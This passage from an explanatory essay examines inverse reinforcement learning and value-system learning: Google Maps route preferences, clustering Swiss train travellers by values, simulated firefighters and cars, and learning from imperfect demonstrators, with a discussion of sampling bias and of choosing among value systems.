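Oliveira and colleagues learned their two rewards from five hours of play. Rao expects the approach to scale with more data about each culture, so that a company could tune a model to a culture before deploying it there. IRL has already worked with far more data than the onion game provided. Rawat and Rust call its use in Google Maps the largest published application they know of. They are repeating a claim that Barnes and colleagues (2023) make about their own work in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*.

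### A hundred and ten million trips

In this study, the state is the stretch of road a traveller is on, and the actions are the turns available at the end of it. Each stretch has a reward of zero or less, and the program looks for rewards that would explain the routes people took. This is difficult because the road network has about 200 million states, and IRL has to solve the whole problem again each time it adjusts the rewards.

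To make this manageable, Barnes and colleagues divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each, using only the trips assigned to that region. They also simplified the map, for example by merging any stretch of road that has only one exit with the stretch it leads to. In a test, this merging and a method for splitting up complicated junctions together made training 2.7 times faster.

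They also reduced the computation needed for planning. Maximum-entropy IRL normally starts from the destination and works outwards step by step. They instead started it with the best route from every point, which ordinary route-finding software can find with little computation. They then assumed that travellers choose partly at random only over the next few stretches of road and follow the best route after that. Looking ten stretches ahead gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with the original method. The final model still needed the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years.

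The 110 million training trips came from people who had switched on navigation in Google Maps during a two-week period. The trips did not include users' identities, and the researchers discarded any with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length. They kept another 10 million trips from different dates for validation.

The reported improvement of 16 to 24% is relative to travel times with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. It refers to how often the program's best route matched the traveller's route exactly:

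| | Hand-tuned costs | IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, worldwide | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Mopeds and scooters, test cities only | 44.8% | 55.6% |

The program still failed to match about half of the car trips exactly, though it often came close. The larger improvement isn't a worldwide result, because Google lacked worldwide data for two-wheelers.

### What the routes reveal

Most of the model's 360 million parameters are separate adjustments for individual stretches of road. In the test cities, routes chosen with a hand-tuned reward matched 42.7% of car trips. A reward based only on weighted features such as distance and road type raised this to 45.5%, and one with an adjustment for every stretch reached 49.3%.

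These adjustments can reflect errors in the map rather than drivers' preferences. The researchers give the example of a road in Nottingham that the map wrongly marked as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the program gave it a large positive adjustment, which improved the routes. A reward learned from a community's behaviour could likewise reflect errors in the researchers' description of the community's circumstances, and those errors would be much harder to spot than a mislabelled road.

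The regional models offer some support for Rao. They predicted routes less well outside their own regions, which Barnes and colleagues attribute to local preferences. Differences in roads, traffic and map quality could contribute too. People using navigation also see a route Google has already suggested, so some trips may show only that they followed the suggestion.

Route preferences are also easier to learn than moral values, because the destination is known, the map lists the alternatives, and researchers can check predictions against millions of other trips. A navigation app can work without identifying whether a driver avoids the street outside a school out of concern for the children or dislike of speed bumps, but an agent that has to decide how to treat children needs that information. The data also leaves out the preferences of people who live on the quiet streets that drivers cut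 through, unless those residents drive there themselves.

The study shows that IRL can learn useful preferences from enormous amounts of data, but it does not show that IRL can learn moral ones. The study also groups people by where they travel, so a single model for Kolkata covers both impatient taxi drivers and nervous learner drivers. The onion-soup study similarly grouped people by how they described themselves.

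### What counts and how much it counts

Another approach is to look for groups in people's choices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) separate two things that the onion-soup reward mixed together. A grounding specifies what counts towards a value by ranking the options by how well they serve it. A value system specifies how much each value matters to a person or group. An option's score is a weighted sum of how well it serves each value, as in the kitchen formula. The weights are positive and add up to one.

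In the kitchen, the grounding of helpfulness might rate leaving an onion on the bridge as more helpful than putting it in one's own pot. Two cooks can share that grounding and still give helpfulness different weights.

Groups can also disagree about a value's grounding, meaning which actions count as serving it. Suppose cooks in one town consider it helpful to give a neighbour an onion unasked, while cooks in another consider it an insult to the neighbour's competence. Both towns may care equally about being helpful, but a program that assumed the first town's grounding for both would conclude that the second town cared less.

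Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that a society mostly agrees on what its values mean, and they acknowledge that this may be false in multicultural societies. This is a serious limitation for culturally attuned AI, because a single system is most likely to serve several communities in those societies.

### Three kinds of train traveller

Their test used data from an older Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train journeys. The journeys differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. These were stated preferences, so they show what people said they would choose rather than what they actually chose.

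The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. They wrote the grounding themselves. A journey counted as more comfortable than another if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. If it was better on only one of these, the program could rank the two journeys in either order. The program reproduced the grounding perfectly, which is unsurprising because it was given the same four features that the researchers had used to write the grounding.

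To find groups, the program starts with several guesses about people's weights and repeats two steps. It assigns each person to the value system that best predicts their choices, then adjusts each value system to fit the people assigned to it.

Suppose one value system gives time a weight of 0.8 and cost 0.2, and another does the reverse. A fast, expensive train scores 0.9 for saving time and 0.3 for saving money, while a slow, cheap one scores 0.5 and 0.8. Under the first value system, the fast train has a weighted total of 0.78 and the slow one 0.56. Under the second, the fast train has 0.42 and the slow one 0.74. The program therefore puts someone who keeps choosing fast trains in the first group, whatever their age, income or ethnicity. It also tries to keep the groups distinct and makes occasional random changes, because the two steps can get stuck on a poor solution.

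With three groups, the average results over ten runs were:

| Main value (its weight) | Travellers | Choices predicted | Travelling on business | Going shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort (0.92) | 262 | 86.5% | 6% | 9% |
| Time (0.70) | 88 | 79.7% | 23% | 3% |
| Cost (0.89) | 38 | 81.6% | 3% | 16% |
| Everyone | 388 | 84.5% | 9% | 8% |

The program did not use trip purpose to form the groups, so it is encouraging that the time group contains about 20 business travellers, where one would expect eight. The cost group contains about six shoppers instead of the expected three, which is much weaker evidence.

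Business travellers may also care less about the fare because their employer pays it. The same person might belong to the time group on Tuesday and the cost group on Saturday, in which case the program's groups represent kinds of trip as much as kinds of people. The researchers suggest that future work adapt value systems to context.

### How many groups are there?

The data did not show how many groups there were. Adding another group nearly always improves the fit, because the program can then match each person to one more value system. In every test, it used as many groups as the researchers allowed.

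They therefore weighed two measures against each other. Representativeness is the average share of a person's choices that their group's value system predicts correctly. Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar value systems disagree. The researchers combined them like this:

conciseness / (1 − representativeness)

The score was highest with two groups, but these predicted only 81.5% of choices, compared with 80.7% for a single value system. The researchers preferred three groups because the improvement was more noticeable. That is reasonable, although using a single value system would also have been defensible.

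A comparison in the supplement makes the case for several groups look even weaker. The researchers trained an ordinary reward network on everyone's choices together, without requiring it to use the three values, and it predicted about 96% of those choices. A flexible network can partly memorise its training data, so it might predict new choices less accurately. Even so, the result suggests that some of the apparent differences between people arose because three simple values could not describe anyone's choices very well. The researchers accept lower accuracy to get weights that people can read.

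A vaguely defined value can also look important merely because it explains whatever the other values do not. With a single group, comfort received almost all the weight. The researchers suspect this was because, in 28% of the choices, nothing fixed which journey was more comfortable, so the program could label whichever one people preferred as the comfortable one. When they relaxed the requirement to follow the grounding, the weights became 0.15 for time, 0.35 for cost and 0.50 for comfort. The risk would be greater with a value like respect, which is much harder to define than comfort on a train.

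The same approach would suit the onion-soup data. A researcher could group the 300 players by how they shared, then check how well the groups matched the labels "Latino" and "White". The match would probably be poor, because the Latino and White players' sharing overlapped so heavily.

### Firefighters and cars

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) extend the method from single decisions, such as choosing a train, to tasks in which many decisions affect later ones, as in cooking. They learn individual agents' value systems from comparisons between courses of action and, using IRL, from demonstrations.

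They tested this in two simulations. In the first, which involves firefighters, it is especially hard to learn what counts towards each value. The second uses a road network inspired by Shanghai, where the values tend to be correlated. This raises the same problem as a bridge that never moves. If the quickest roads are always the most comfortable, we cannot tell from drivers' routes whether they care about speed or comfort.

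Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, then applied the search for groups to tasks of this kind. In one environment, firefighters balance professionalism (good professional practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). In the other, a car has to reach its destination (achievement) while respecting pedestrians (safety) and avoiding bumpy roads (comfort). The researchers simulated all the agents, so they knew the agents' true weights.

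| | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents | 15 | 28 |
| True value systems | 5 | 14 |
| Groups found | 4 or 5 | 4 to 6 |
| Preferences predicted | 96.8% | 90.8% |
| Preferences predicted by an existing method | 92.2% | 89.0% |

These figures come from comparisons that the researchers held back for testing. In the car environment, the program combined 14 value systems into about five groups and still predicted most preferences, so a few groups can summarise a varied population fairly well. But grouping hides real differences between agents, and the program, which predicted 9% of preferences wrongly, may make more of these errors for an agent with an unusual value system.

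The program starts from recorded comparisons and learns how an agent with each group's value system would act. It then shows the simulated agents examples of its own behaviour, asks which they prefer, and revises the rewards and groups. An earlier version that skipped these questions predicted only 77.1% of preferences in the car environment, and its rewards led to incompetent behaviour in both environments. A reward that ranks the recorded examples fairly well can still lead to poor behaviour when an agent uses it to do something new.

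Asking so many questions would be a burden for real people. Each simulated agent in the car environment made 800 comparisons before any of the extra ones: 200 according to its own preferences and 200 for each of the three values. Half of these were only for testing. The Swiss travellers answered nine questions. The researchers agree that practical use would require fewer questions during training.

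### Demonstrators who each get something wrong

People may also behave differently because they are good at different things. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn from several people who share a goal but all pursue it imperfectly.

This method keeps every reward that is compatible with each demonstrator's known level of skill, rather than looking for one best reward. The program receives a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible performance, and rules out any reward under which someone would have done worse than their limit allows.

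In the kitchen, suppose cooking an onion is worth 1 point and sharing one is worth an unknown *v* points. A thrifty cook shares 20% of her onions and a generous cook shares 90%. Someone tells the program that the thrifty cook loses at most 0.40 points per onion compared with the best possible cook, and the generous cook loses at most 0.18.

If *v* is above 1, the best cook shares everything. The thrifty cook then loses 0.8 × (*v* − 1) points per onion, so *v* can be at most 1.5. If *v* is below 1, the best cook shares nothing. The generous cook then loses 0.9 × (1 − *v*), so *v* must be at least 0.8.

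| Cook | Onions shared | Largest allowed loss | Values of *v* that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifty | 20% | 0.40 | −1 to 1.5 |
| Generous | 90% | 0.18 | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| Both | | | 0.8 to 1.5 |

The two cooks together can narrow down the answer even if neither is right. Another demonstrator either narrows the range further or leaves it unchanged.

But *v* = 1 always fits, just as a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour. To avoid uninformative rewards like these, the researchers choose the fitting reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a baseline they assume is worse, such as acting at random. Here a random cook shares 50% of her onions and the two demonstrators average 55%, so the program would choose 1.5. If the generous cook had shared 75%, the average would have fallen below 50% and the program would have chosen the lowest value that fitted.

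The researchers tested the method on a grid of 400 squares with 20 hidden shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the learned reward (lower is better). As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to reward whatever the demonstrators did often, including their mistakes.

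They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems that required five tools. Each of the five artificial demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. With all five demonstrators, the model scored the perfect answer above a nearly perfect one 75% of the time. These are good results for combining partial skills, though the researchers designed the demonstrators with the kind of gaps the method can fill.

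The method is much less suitable for combining cultures, because it assumes everyone has the same goal. Suppose sharing is worth 0.5 points to the thrifty cook and 1.8 to the generous one. Even if both cooks stay well within their limits by their own standards, the program would return a range of 0.8 to 1.5, which contains neither value.

Setting the limits would be difficult too, because a researcher would have to know the right amount of generosity to say how far Latino or White players fell short of it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest adjusting unknown limits while monitoring how well the program performs. That makes sense for arithmetic, where people can check the answers, but there is no comparable way to check how many onions someone should give a neighbour.

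### What more data would fix

Rao is right that IRL can handle much more data. The Google Maps study used about 37,000 times as many recordings as the onion-soup study, and its regional models suggest that local data can be useful. More recordings from each culture would make the learned rewards more stable and could reveal differences too small to detect with 300 people.

Recruiting more players would not make an unrepresentative sample representative. The standard error of the White players' average was about 0.015 onions per soup. If the researchers had recruited 19,000 White players in the same way instead of 190, the standard error would have fallen to about 0.0015. But the sample would still have contained too many women, so the average would have been biased despite being very precise.

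Researchers can correct an imbalance that they have measured, but this may be harder with a company's own data. Its recordings would come mainly from its customers, who probably differ from their neighbours in income, age and willingness to let a company record them. A company entering a new country would have few recordings from there, although Rao suggests tuning the model at that point.

Outsiders might not be able to check the sample either. Barnes and colleagues could not publish their trip data because of users' privacy. Privacy would matter even more for recordings of how people treat their relatives and neighbours, so a community might have to trust a company's account of whose behaviour its AI had learned from.

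Google could also collect trips as a by-product of a service people already used, and the data included each journey's destination and possible routes. Nothing similar exists for altruism. A camera in a kitchen might record someone giving food away, but not what the giver gave up or what else they could have done for the other person. Someone would have to add that information to each recording, so more recordings would mean more work.

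### Which value system should the machine use?

Even with perfect data, a program that found several value systems would still need a way to choose between them. A travel app could avoid choosing one for everyone by recommending comfortable journeys to one passenger and cheap ones to another, since one passenger's recommendations need not affect anyone else's. It would first need to observe a new passenger's choices, and it should let her correct its guess about what she values.

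A railway company using the same results to plan its timetable would have to choose one timetable for everyone. It could follow the comfort group, which includes 68% of the travellers. It could average everyone's weights, which gives roughly 0.69 for comfort, 0.18 for time and 0.13 for cost, but this average describes none of the three groups. Or it could try to do as well as possible for whichever group was worst off. MaxMin-RLHF takes this last approach, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted their way of finding groups from it.

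Each rule would favour different passengers, and the survey answers show only which journeys people wanted for themselves. A passenger who always picks the most comfortable train may still think that the company should prioritise cheap fares for poorer people. The company would have to ask about that separately.
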